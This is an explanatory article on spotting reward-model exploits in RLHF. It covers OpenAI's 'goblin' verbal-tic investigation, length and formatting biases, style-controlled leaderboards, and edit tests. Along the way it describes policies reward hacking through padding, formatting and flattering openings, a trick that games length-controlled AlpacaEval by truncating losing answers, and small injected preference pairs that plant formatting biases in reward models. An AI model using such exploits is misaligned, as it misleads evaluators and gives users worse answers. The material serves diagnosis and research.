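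The figures also make broken text an unlikely explanation for the fall in human ratings. The share of broken answers rose by two percentage points between the middle checkpoint and the final policy. Even if every additional broken answer had turned a certain win into a loss, the win rate would have fallen by only two points, but it fell by 18. This check covers only text that is obviously broken within a single answer, so it could miss a policy that gives nearly the same answer to every prompt.

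Best-of-n can't show how the reward model scores text that the SFT model almost never writes. With 16 answers per prompt, a token that appears in one answer out of 1,000 will turn up on only about 1.6% of prompts, however highly the reward model scores it. Reinforcement learning, however, can make the token common.

Developers can find some reward exploits by writing suspicious answers themselves and scoring them. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports that building a set of such tests exposed three exploits in its draft reward before training began. One was a fluent answer that earned full marks but contained no computation. The paper's design also includes a policy trained on random rewards with the same data and number of steps. If a feature spreads under random rewards too, the real reward isn't needed to explain it. This control requires an extra training run.

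These checks are worth running even on a well-regarded reward model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examined five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art at the time, and still found biases involving length, sycophancy, overconfidence and the styles of particular language models. A policy that exploits a style bias may change its whole manner of writing, and counting one feature at a time will capture only part of that change.

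### OpenAI's goblin investigation

The most detailed public example of this kind of investigation in a deployed model is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026), which traces the growing use of the word "goblin" over several versions of the GPT-5 models. The reward involved was designed to encourage a particular personality. OpenAI does not say whether it was trained on human comparisons, so the case is evidence about reinforcement learning in general and perhaps not about RLHF in the narrow sense.

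After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began to check for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. Both words were still uncommon enough that the increase did not seem especially alarming.

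With GPT-5.4, users and employees noticed a larger increase, and OpenAI looked at where the words occurred. Many were in conversations where the user had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average of all other responses.

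This still left two possible causes. The system prompt for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language and told the model to acknowledge the world's strangeness, so a model might mention goblins even if no reward had encouraged it to.

OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to help compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Because both groups of outputs answered the same problems, differences between tasks could not explain the result.

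The comparison is good evidence, but it does not separate the effect of the words from that of a playful style. An output that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. The 76.2% also measures how consistently the reward favored these outputs, not by how much. OpenAI could have learned more about the effect of the words by replacing "goblin" with a plain noun and scoring the output again.

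The habit also appeared outside the Nerdy personality, where this reward did not apply. To explain this, OpenAI tracked the words through training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, and the company concluded that the style had transferred from responses with the prompt to responses without it. It also describes how the habit could reinforce itself. Rewarded outputs contain the words, some of those outputs become training examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model is then more likely to produce the words.

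A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Telling the tics from legitimate uses required examining the words in context, because word counts alone would not have shown the difference.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and the creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also removed the reward signal that favored the words and filtered training data that contained them. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 even without the Nerdy personality. The drop in GPT-5.4 shows the effect of removing the personality from a deployed product. OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained after the changes to the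 reward and data, so it remains unproven that those changes worked.

OpenAI added an instruction to the developer prompt for GPT-5.5 in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it as forbidding mentions of goblins and several other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* reports that users had already noticed GPT-5.5 calling software bugs gremlins and goblins. In a post reproduced in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, Ethan Mollick reasoned that system prompts are usually kept minimal, so the model would presumably mention goblins a lot without the instruction.

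User complaints led to the discovery of the problem, and word counts confirmed it. Neither a fall in an evaluation score nor a jump in a training metric had revealed it. A developer looking for an unknown exploit should therefore use repeated complaints to help decide what to count, even when the standard evaluations look normal.

### Automated feature discovery

Someone at OpenAI happened to suggest looking for goblins. Automated methods try to reduce this dependence on luck by having a language model propose many differences and then checking each one on more data. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) used GPT-3 to propose differences from a few representative samples and a second model to check them on a larger set. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to propose reasons for a reward model's choices.

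*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) requires every proposed feature to come with a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. A language model proposes features without seeing the labels, which are the categories the features might predict. Another model checks whether the code matches the feature's description and requests corrections if it doesn't. UNMASK then removes duplicates and runs the remaining code on every example. It keeps a feature if the feature is associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part, after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

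Ravuru and Srivastava applied these steps to RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models in which each prompt has chosen and rejected answers. They ran the search separately on its six subsets:

| Subset | Features found | Example | More common in | Odds ratio |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words | rejected answers | 6.39 |
| Safety | 61 | Refusal of a request involving personal information | chosen answers | 161 |
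| Math | 4 | An offer to help solve the problem step by step | chosen answers | 22.7 |
| Factuality | 3 | Markdown section headers | chosen answers | 2.83 |
| Ties | 195 | Much longer than the prompt | rejected answers | 2.00 |
| Precise IF | 0 | – | – | – |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a label with and without the feature. In the Focus subset, 82% of answers longer than 300 words were rejected, so the odds of rejection were about 4.6 to 1. An odds ratio of 6.39 means the odds for shorter answers were about 0.7 to 1, or a 42% rejection rate.

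UNMASK identified length, formatting and refusal phrases, all familiar from earlier work. Ravuru and Srivastava say that it recovered known biases of reward models without being set up to look for them, but they did not test a reward model on this benchmark. Their results show that length predicts the benchmark's labels, not that a reward model relies on length. The labels record which answers the benchmark treats as better. In the Focus subset those were usually the shorter and less formatted ones, so a reward model with the common preference for long answers would do badly there.

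Some of the features may also be good reasons to choose an answer. Refusing is often the correct response to a request for someone's personal information, so refusal phrases should predict the chosen answer. A feature can also predict the label but have little effect on a classifier. On two collections of movie reviews, UNMASK found words that strongly predicted whether a review was positive, with average odds ratios of about 5. When Ravuru and Srivastava edited out the words that were common enough to test, the classifier's predictions barely changed. On another task, a pattern with an odds ratio of 10 had no reliable effect on either classifier they tested.

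None of UNMASK's 95 candidate features passed in the Precise IF subset, which tests whether answers follow exact instructions. Ravuru and Srivastava can't tell whether the subset contains no superficial patterns or contains some that their short pieces of code could not express. The method cannot detect shortcuts that depend on topic, general style or meaning, so it would probably miss vague or flattering answers that use no fixed phrases.

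For the invented run, a developer could search twice with different labels, first labeling which of two answers the reward model scored higher, then which one people preferred. A feature that predicts a higher reward but also predicts that people prefer the other answer would be a strong candidate for an exploit. The statistical test should compare answers within each pair, since two answers to the same prompt are not independent.

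### Imagined and harmless differences

People and language models readily find patterns in a small set of texts. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023), GPT-3 proposed 60 possible differences for each pair of text collections, but many were no more common in one collection than in the other. UNMASK's statistical filter also did not remove a pattern in the Ties subset, where the names of Harry Potter houses predicted the chosen answer with an odds ratio of 3.6. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to noise from a particular topic. Testing on separate data removes many accidental patterns, but some can remain if both parts of the data contain the same peculiar questions.

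The description of a real difference can also be wrong. Pope and colleagues tested their method by secretly instructing one copy of a model to adopt each of 36 personas in turn. Nearly every group of prompts produced a difference that passed the statistical test, but only about 65% produced one that matched the persona. The other descriptions usually named a related but less specific trait. Even with these, the judge scored a random answer from the correct model above one from the other model about 90% of the time. Similarly, a reader might correctly notice that a policy has become "more enthusiastic" when the reward model is responding to exclamation marks.

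Other differences are real and correctly described but harmless. OpenAI notes that a single "little goblin" could even be charming, and the word became a problem only through repetition. In the invented run, 57 of the final policy's 300 answers open by praising the question. If its win rate is 43% on those prompts and 42% on the others, there is no sign that raters minded the praise. With only 57 comparisons, however, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so a moderate dislike could easily go unnoticed.

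## Statistics on length and style

In the invented run, the average answer grew from 180 to 330 words while the mean reward rose by 0.90. The developer cannot tell from these averages alone how much of the gain came with the extra words, but can estimate it by comparing answers of similar length. The developer can then split the human ratings by length too.

### Reward gains at similar lengths

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in RLHF is associated with longer answers. They used PPO to train policies based on Llama-7B, a small model by present standards, on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, where users' upvotes determined the preferred answer. RLCD contains conversations for which a language model wrote both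 the preferred and the rejected answers. PPO made answers longer on all three datasets.

The researchers sorted the answers of the SFT model and the policy into bins 20 tokens wide. Within each bin they subtracted the SFT model's mean reward from the policy's. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers. The result is the non-length reward gain:

$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b^{\text{SFT}} + n_b^{\text{PPO}}}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{PPO}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{SFT}}\right)$$

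Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, r̄_b is their mean reward, and N is the total number of answers from both models. Dividing the non-length gain by the total gain gives its share:

| Preference data | Average tokens, SFT | Average tokens, PPO | Total reward gain | Non-length gain | Non-length share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
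| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, answers of the same length scored almost the same before and after PPO. But the PPO model's answers were so much longer that few length bins held many answers from both models. A bin with answers from only one model can't be used to measure the difference, so the 2.0% depends on unusually long SFT answers and unusually short PPO ones.

Singhal and colleagues therefore trained further policies with three times the KL penalty, which kept the average WebGPT answer to 120 tokens. The share of the reward gain not explained by length was then 15.1% on WebGPT, 56.5% on Stack and 19.1% on RLCD. The total gain on WebGPT was much smaller, at 0.20. Length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD, but the share depends on how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

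The higher share on Stack may partly reflect a limit on length. The SFT model's answers there already averaged 203 tokens and generation stopped at 256, so the policy had little room to earn reward by writing more.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues also trained policies with a reward that ignored everything except length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

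The target length L was 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. An answer of exactly that length earned 1, and an answer half as long earned 0.5, whatever either of them contained. The table gives each method's win rate against the SFT model:

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
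| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of 8 SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one. However, the comparisons used AlpacaFarm, which simulates human judges with 12 annotators built on OpenAI's models. Singhal and colleagues note that these annotators may favor length. The experiment shows that a simulated win rate can fail to distinguish a learned reward model from a length-only reward, but it doesn't show whether people would have liked the two policies equally well.

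A judge's preference for length cannot explain all of the results. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. The policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%, so training must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty was responsible. It penalizes repetitive filler, which is unlikely under the SFT model, and so may have pushed the policy to reach the target length with fuller descriptions. Removing the penalty lowered win rates on WebGPT and RLCD, which fits this explanation, but made almost no difference on Stack.

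### The invented run by length

Suppose the developer in the invented run counts answers of up to 250 words as short and all others as long:

| Answers | Share, SFT model | Mean reward, SFT model | Share, final policy | Mean reward, final policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short | 80% | −0.2 | 20% | 0.1 |
| Long | 20% | 0.8 | 80% | 1.1 |

The overall mean rewards are 0.00 and 0.90, as before. The reward rises by 0.30 within each bin, so a third of the total gain is not due to length. The remaining 0.60 comes from the shift in length, because 60% of the answers moved from the short bin to the long one, where answers score one point higher.

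The choice of weights makes no difference here because both bins gained the same amount. If short answers had gained 0.5 and long ones 0.1, weighting by the SFT model's mix of lengths would give a non-length gain of 0.42, and weighting by the final policy's mix would give 0.18. Combining the two mixes, as Singhal and colleagues did, would give 0.30. A developer who reports a non-length share should therefore also report the weights.

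Two bins are also very coarse. If the long answers average 300 words for the SFT model and 370 for the final policy, for example, some of the 0.30 could still be a reward for length. Narrower bins reduce this problem but contain fewer answers each, and with only 500 answers from each model, some of the differences would be very noisy.

Another weakness is that the bins mix different prompts. The SFT model's long answers may score well because they respond to prompts on which every answer scores well. Since both models answered the same 500 prompts, the developer can avoid this by comparing pairs. On 200 prompts the two answers fall in the same bin, and on the other 300 the SFT model's answer is short and the final policy's is long. Suppose the average reward lead is 0.30 in the first group and 1.30 in the second, which agrees with the bins. The developer can then set the human ratings beside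 the preference that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for each average lead:

| Prompts | Number | Average reward lead | Predicted preference | Human win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both answers in the same bin | 200 | 0.30 | 57% | 51% |
| Final policy's answer longer | 300 | 1.30 | 79% | 36% |
| All | 500 | 0.90 | 71% | 42% |

When the answers are similar in length, the human win rate is 51% and the reward model predicts 57%, a gap within the margin of error of about seven points. When the final policy's answer is longer, the prediction and the human win rate differ by 43 points. The human win rates in the two groups differ by 15 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 24 points, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

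These figures make length a likely cause of the decline since the middle checkpoint, but they do not explain all of it. Even if the final policy had won 51% of comparisons on all 500 prompts, it would still have been nine points below the middle checkpoint's 60%. The developer should split the middle checkpoint's ratings in the same way. If raters liked that policy's longer answers, some growth in length was useful and only the later growth may have been harmful. If its win rate was already 60% on answers of similar length, something other than length has probably become worse since then.

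### Correlation across prompts and within them

Many developers calculate a single correlation between length and reward over all answers, which can be badly misleading. Suppose answers to a question about a capital city are 40, 60 and 80 words long, with rewards of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, and answers to a request for an essay are 400, 420 and 440 words long, with rewards of 3.2, 3.0 and 2.8. The correlation over all six answers is 0.97, even though longer answers to each prompt score lower.

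Conversely, if difficult questions draw long answers and low rewards, the pooled correlation may be near zero or negative even though the reward model favors the longer answer to every question. *Poolwise* estimates that differences between prompts account for around half the variation in reward, which suggests that these differences are often large.

The correlation within prompts is the more useful of the two for explaining what a policy learns. GRPO and PPO both compare each reward with the reward expected for that prompt, so if every answer to a prompt would receive a high reward, that reward does little to push the policy toward longer answers.

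Singhal and colleagues calculated the within-prompt correlation between length and reward from eight answers to each prompt. It averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Length predicted the preferences themselves much less well. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the preferred one in only 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. The researchers also followed the reward models through training and found that most of their confident wrong predictions favored the longer answer. A developer can look for the same pattern in held-out preference pairs without training a policy.

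A correlation does not measure how much reward an extra word brings. For that, the developer can fit a line with a separate starting point for each prompt:

$$r_{ij} = a_i + b\,\ell_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here r is the reward of answer j to prompt i, ℓ is the answer's length in words, and e is the error. The term a_i accounts for whatever the answers to prompt i have in common, and b is the additional reward per word. For example, if b is 0.002, 150 more words add 0.30 to the reward.

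In the invented run, best-of-16 selection made the average answer 25 words longer, which allows a rough estimate of the within-prompt correlation between length and reward. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 16 is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If the lengths of answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 40 words and are linearly related to reward, the 25-word increase implies a correlation of about 25/(1.77 × 40), or 0.35.

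### Regression with several features

Besides the change in length, lists became much more common in the invented run, and a list usually adds words. Sorting answers by length and by the number of lists, headers and bold phrases at once would leave most bins almost empty. Regression handles several features together by assuming a simple relation between each one and the outcome.

The best-known example is style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced for Chatbot Arena, the former name of Arena. It adds style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

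$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma^{\top} z), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Each β is the strength of a model, z holds the differences in style between the two answers, and γ holds the weight of each difference. Fitting the formula to users' votes estimates the strengths and weights together. Two models' strengths then predict how they would compare if their answers had the same style.

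LMSYS measured four features: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. For each feature it divided the difference between the two answers by their sum and then normalized the result. An additional 20 tokens therefore count for much more when the shorter answer has 20 tokens than when it has 500. The coefficients depended heavily on which features were in the regression:

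| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When length was left out, lists had a coefficient of 0.111. Adding length reduced it to 0.031, so most of the apparent preference for lists was also consistent with a preference for longer answers. Adding formatting barely changed the coefficient for length. Between two otherwise equal models, one unit of the normalized length difference raises the predicted preference from 50% to about 56%, compared with about 51% for one unit of the list difference.

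Some rankings changed considerably with all four controls. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Developers who chose a model from the ordinary ranking might therefore have chosen partly on style.

Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. The style coefficients may not carry over from one kind of task to another. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in August 2025 the search leaderboard went back to ordinary Bradley-Terry scores by default, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 Arena used the same kind of regression to correct votes from conversations already under way for two other biases, one toward the answer on the left and one toward models from the same organization as the model that had written the earlier responses.

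A later version of the method added the number of emojis and the emotional tone of the answer, which a language model classified. Arena found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests that the result for negative answers is probably due to users who ask the model to insult them as a joke. If so, the preferred tone depends on the request, and an average over all prompts could mislead a developer about how to answer an ordinary question.

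Language models that serve as judges have a length bias too. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fitted the judge's preferences with

$$P(m \succ b) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta\ell}{s}\right) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

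The first term is the general difference between model m and baseline b. The second is the effect of the length difference Δℓ, which has standard deviation s. The tanh function levels off, so the thousandth additional word has much less effect than the tenth. The last term allows for instructions x that suit one model better than the other. Setting Δℓ to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

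To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked six models to be either concise or as detailed as possible. The baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, had win rates against its own standard answers that ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% without length control and from 41.9% to 51.6% with it. Length control also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement could have been chance (p = 0.07).

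Length control can fail if a model's answers are nearly all long or nearly all short, because the regression must then extrapolate to a length at which it has hardly any examples. Statisticians call the requirement for examples of both long and short answers positivity, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check whether it is met. One possible remedy is to prompt the model for some shorter and some longer answers.

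Dubois and colleagues also showed how someone could exploit the correction. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters unless the answer was much better than the baseline's and similar in length. The regression then attributed the losses to short length, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A weak penalty on the length coefficient reduced it to 12.2%. A policy that gives very short answers when it is likely to fail could benefit in the same way.

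The developer can look for an exploit by fitting one regression to the difference in reward between paired answers and another to human preference on the same pairs, then comparing each feature's two coefficients. The reward regression doesn't require raters, so it can include thousands of additional pairs.

In the invented run, it would be hard to separate the effect of lists from that of length with these regressions. If the two differences had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of each coefficient would be 1/√(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 1.7 times as large as with unrelated features, and the developer would need about 2.8 times as many comparisons for the same precision. The run also has no pair in which the SFT model's answer is long and the final policy's is short, so the estimate at equal length depends mostly on the 200 pairs in which both answers fall in the same length bin.

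### When the optimizer makes answers longer

Length can also increase without any preference for it in the reward model. The clearest possible cause is the way GRPO distributes credit over tokens. GRPO converts the reward of each of the G answers to a prompt into an advantage, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the group's average. Without the clipping of large updates and the KL penalty, the objective is

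$$J = \frac{1}{G}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\frac{A_i}{T_i}\,\rho_{i,t}\right]$$

where the sums cover all G answers and their tokens, A_i is the advantage of answer i, T_i is its length in tokens, and ρ_{i,t} is the probability of token t under the updated policy divided by its probability when the answer was sampled. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, and the objective divides it by the answer's length.

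If two bad answers of 100 and 500 tokens both have an advantage of −1, dividing by length gives each token a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.002 in the long one. Training therefore discourages the short answer's tokens five times as strongly. For good answers of the same lengths with an advantage of +1, it encourages the short answer's tokens five times as strongly. Dividing by length thus tends to make bad answers longer and good answers shorter, so the average length can move either way.

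In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue that answers grow in this kind of training mainly because the advantage is spread evenly over tokens and then scaled by length. They studied mathematical tasks with automatic checks of the final answer, so no learned reward model could have favored length. The DeepSeek-R1 paper, which introduced a reasoning model trained with GRPO, instead attributes that model's longer answers to useful habits such as reflection and self-checking. The formula alone cannot settle this disagreement, because longer working may well lead to more correct answers on hard problems, and then even an unbiased reward would encourage length.

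The within-prompt correlation between reward and length is a good first test for an RLHF run. If longer answers to the same prompt do not score higher but the policy keeps writing more, the optimizer is a likely cause. Singhal and colleagues trained a harmlessness reward model whose scores had a within-prompt correlation with length of about −0.3, and PPO with this reward did not make answers longer. In their setup, at least, PPO did not always lengthen answers.

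In the invented run, best-of-16 sampling added 25 words, which is evidence that the reward model favors longer answers. The final policy's answers, however, were 150 words longer than the SFT model's. Stronger optimization against the same reward model could explain the larger increase. GRPO's division of the loss by response length could also explain it, if the developer used GRPO.

The developer can sample a group of answers to each prompt and check which ones have become longer. Suppose the lower-scoring half now averages 400 words and the higher-scoring half 260. This would fit the GRPO explanation, whereas a reward model that favors length should usually give longer answers higher scores. Both causes may be present, and on some prompts the lower-scoring answers may be long only because the policy generates unfocused text when it can't answer the question.

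A more direct test is to repeat a short part of the run with the same reward model and prompts but without the division by each answer's length. Samineni and colleagues describe Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that removes both this division and the division of the advantage by the group's standard deviation. For this test, it is better to remove only the division by length. If answers then stop growing, the optimizer caused much of the growth. If they grow as before, the reward model is the more likely cause.

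### Longer answers may also contain more

Even a strong relation between length and reward does not prove that the reward model responds to length itself. A longer answer may include a step, an example or a warning that people want and a shorter one omits. LMSYS gives the example of written-out reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. Controlling for length would then remove some real quality from the comparison. In the invented run, the 0.60 of reward associated with the shift in length may therefore include some reward for useful information.

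The non-length gain is similarly ambiguous. Some or all of the remaining 0.30 could come from other exploits, because an answer can become more flattering or use more bold text with hardly any change in word count.

Human votes are no easier to interpret. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a leaderboard of chat models, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, even after a regression controlled for length, formatting and the models. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a longer wait with more careful thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured difference between the answers may be responsible. Neither correlation alone shows that making an answer longer or slower improves it.

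The 36% win rate in the invented run also has several possible explanations. Raters may have disliked the padding. The extra text may have contained factual mistakes, or the 300 prompts may have been simple questions that the SFT model's short answers already covered completely. A regression can adjust for mistakes or prompt difficulty only if the developer has measured them. Changing an answer's length while keeping its content and prompt the same would test the effect of length more directly.

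## Editing an answer's length or format and scoring it again

A controlled edit changes only one feature of an answer. The developer scores the original and the edited version with the reward model. Both respond to the same prompt with the same content, so a difference in score must come from the edited feature. People then compare the two versions without knowing which is the original.

The human comparison is necessary because a reward for length or formatting may be deserved. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) offers a way to remove length bias, but it leaves open whether human preferences are really independent of length. The two comparisons together separate six cases:

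| | The feature raises the reward | The feature does not raise the reward |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer answers with it | Useful feature | Useful feature that earns no reward |
| People have no preference | Exploit, but not a cause of worse ratings | Harmless change |
| People prefer answers without it | Exploit that lowers the ratings | Problem with another origin, such as the optimizer |

*DynaCF* (2026) edits the preferred answer in a pair, leaves the rejected one unchanged, and records how much the preferred answer's lead changes and whether it disappears. For example, if the lead is 0.4 and removing bold text lowers the preferred answer's score by 0.5, the preference flips. *DynaCF* uses the absolute size of the change, which is enough to find unstable preferences. A developer looking for an exploit also needs the sign, because a reward model that penalizes bold text doesn't encourage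 a policy to use it.

### Answers with and without formatting

The most extensive edit tests of formatting come from Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*. They began by counting features in existing preference data. The table shows the average length of preferred and rejected answers in three collections, and the share of answers with each feature:

| Data and judge | Answers | Words | Exclamation marks | Links | Affirmative opening |
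|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LMSYS-Arena, users | preferred | 192 | 18.5% | 1.20% | 7.3% |
| | rejected | 160 | 15.8% | 1.08% | 6.5% |
| AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | preferred | 325 | 23.3% | 1.58% | 10.1% |
| | rejected | 239 | 21.8% | 1.32% | 9.1% |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-4 | preferred | 198 | 22.5% | 3.17% | 10.9% |
| | rejected | 175 | 24.0% | 2.32% | 11.7% |

Users and GPT-4 chose answers with bold text and lists more often than answers without them, and GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger. In UltraFeedback, exclamation marks and affirmative openings, such as "Sure, here are", were slightly more common among rejected answers. GPT-4 had rated those answers separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that such specific criteria leave less room for formatting to affect the result.

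These counts have the same weakness as the correlations between length and reward. The preferred answers were longer in every collection, and a longer answer has more chances to include an exclamation mark.

Zhang and colleagues therefore collected answers from several language models, selected ones that contained a given feature, and removed it. They made 200 pairs for each feature, in which the two answers were otherwise identical. The next table shows how often each model preferred the version with the feature, counting ties as half:

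| Model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links | Affirmative opening |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% | 47.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
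| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% | 30.5% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 72.0% | 58.0% | 21.0% |

Two of the figures for lists are uncertain, because the paper's breakdown of wins, ties and losses implies 71% for GPT-4 Turbo and 82% for Zephyr.

With 200 pairs, the margin of error is up to seven percentage points, so ArmoRM's 50.5% for lists does not show a preference. FsfairX gave the version without emojis a higher score in 170 of 200 pairs. If a policy trained against FsfairX began to fill its answers with emojis, a reward for emojis would be an unlikely cause. A reward model can strongly favor one kind of formatting and penalize another, so a developer should test each kind with a separate edit.

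Even a tiny preference can produce a very high win rate, because reward models almost never give two answers exactly the same score. GPT-4 Turbo, by contrast, could declare a tie and did so for 53% of the list pairs. The average difference in score is more useful than the win rate for estimating how much reward a policy could gain.

Zhang and colleagues also give examples in which formatting outweighed content for GPT-4. One question asked how long a shadow a 60-meter building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Two answers correctly gave about 148.5 meters, and GPT-4 preferred the one with more rigorous notation. When they added bold text to the other answer, GPT-4 preferred that one instead. They chose the example to illustrate the effect, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

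The researchers treat 50% as the correct win rate for an unbiased model. This assumes that the formatting has no value, which is doubtful for lists. The language models presumably used many of these lists where a list suited the question, and a recipe may be harder to follow when its steps run together. Only models judged the edited pairs, so the results show what the models prefer but not which of those preferences are mistakes.

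### Adding a preference to the training data

To test where such preferences come from, Zhang and colleagues created them deliberately. They selected 71,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback and deleted those with the formatting they wanted to study. They trained a baseline reward model on the remainder. For other reward models they added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had bold text or a list and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They then repeated the edit test:

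| Share of pairs added | Preference for bold after adding bold pairs | Preference for lists after adding list pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

Adding at most about 500 pairs (0.70%) raised the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. The added pairs very likely caused the increase, since they were the only intended difference between the reward models. But the test may exaggerate the effect, because the researchers made the added pairs and the test pairs by the same method. A reward model could have learned to recognize text from which a list had been removed.

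Policies trained with these reward models then picked up the injected preferences. In the first experiment, the starting model, Llama-3-8B-it, wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts. A reward model picked the best and worst answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained the starting model on these pairs with DPO. They did this with four reward models: the baseline, one biased toward bold text, one biased toward lists and one biased toward both. Training with the reward model biased toward bold text led to more bold text than training with the baseline. But all four policies used more bold text and lists than the starting model, so some of the increase would have happened without the injected data.

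For a second experiment they chose a starting model that rarely used bold text and a reward model biased toward both features. One policy trained with DPO on a single batch of answers from the starting model. Another trained with DPO in three rounds, and each round used fresh answers from the current policy. A third trained with PPO, which also learns from fresh answers:

| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate | Accuracy on MATH |
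|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 30.0% |
| DPO, one batch | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 31.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 30.7% |
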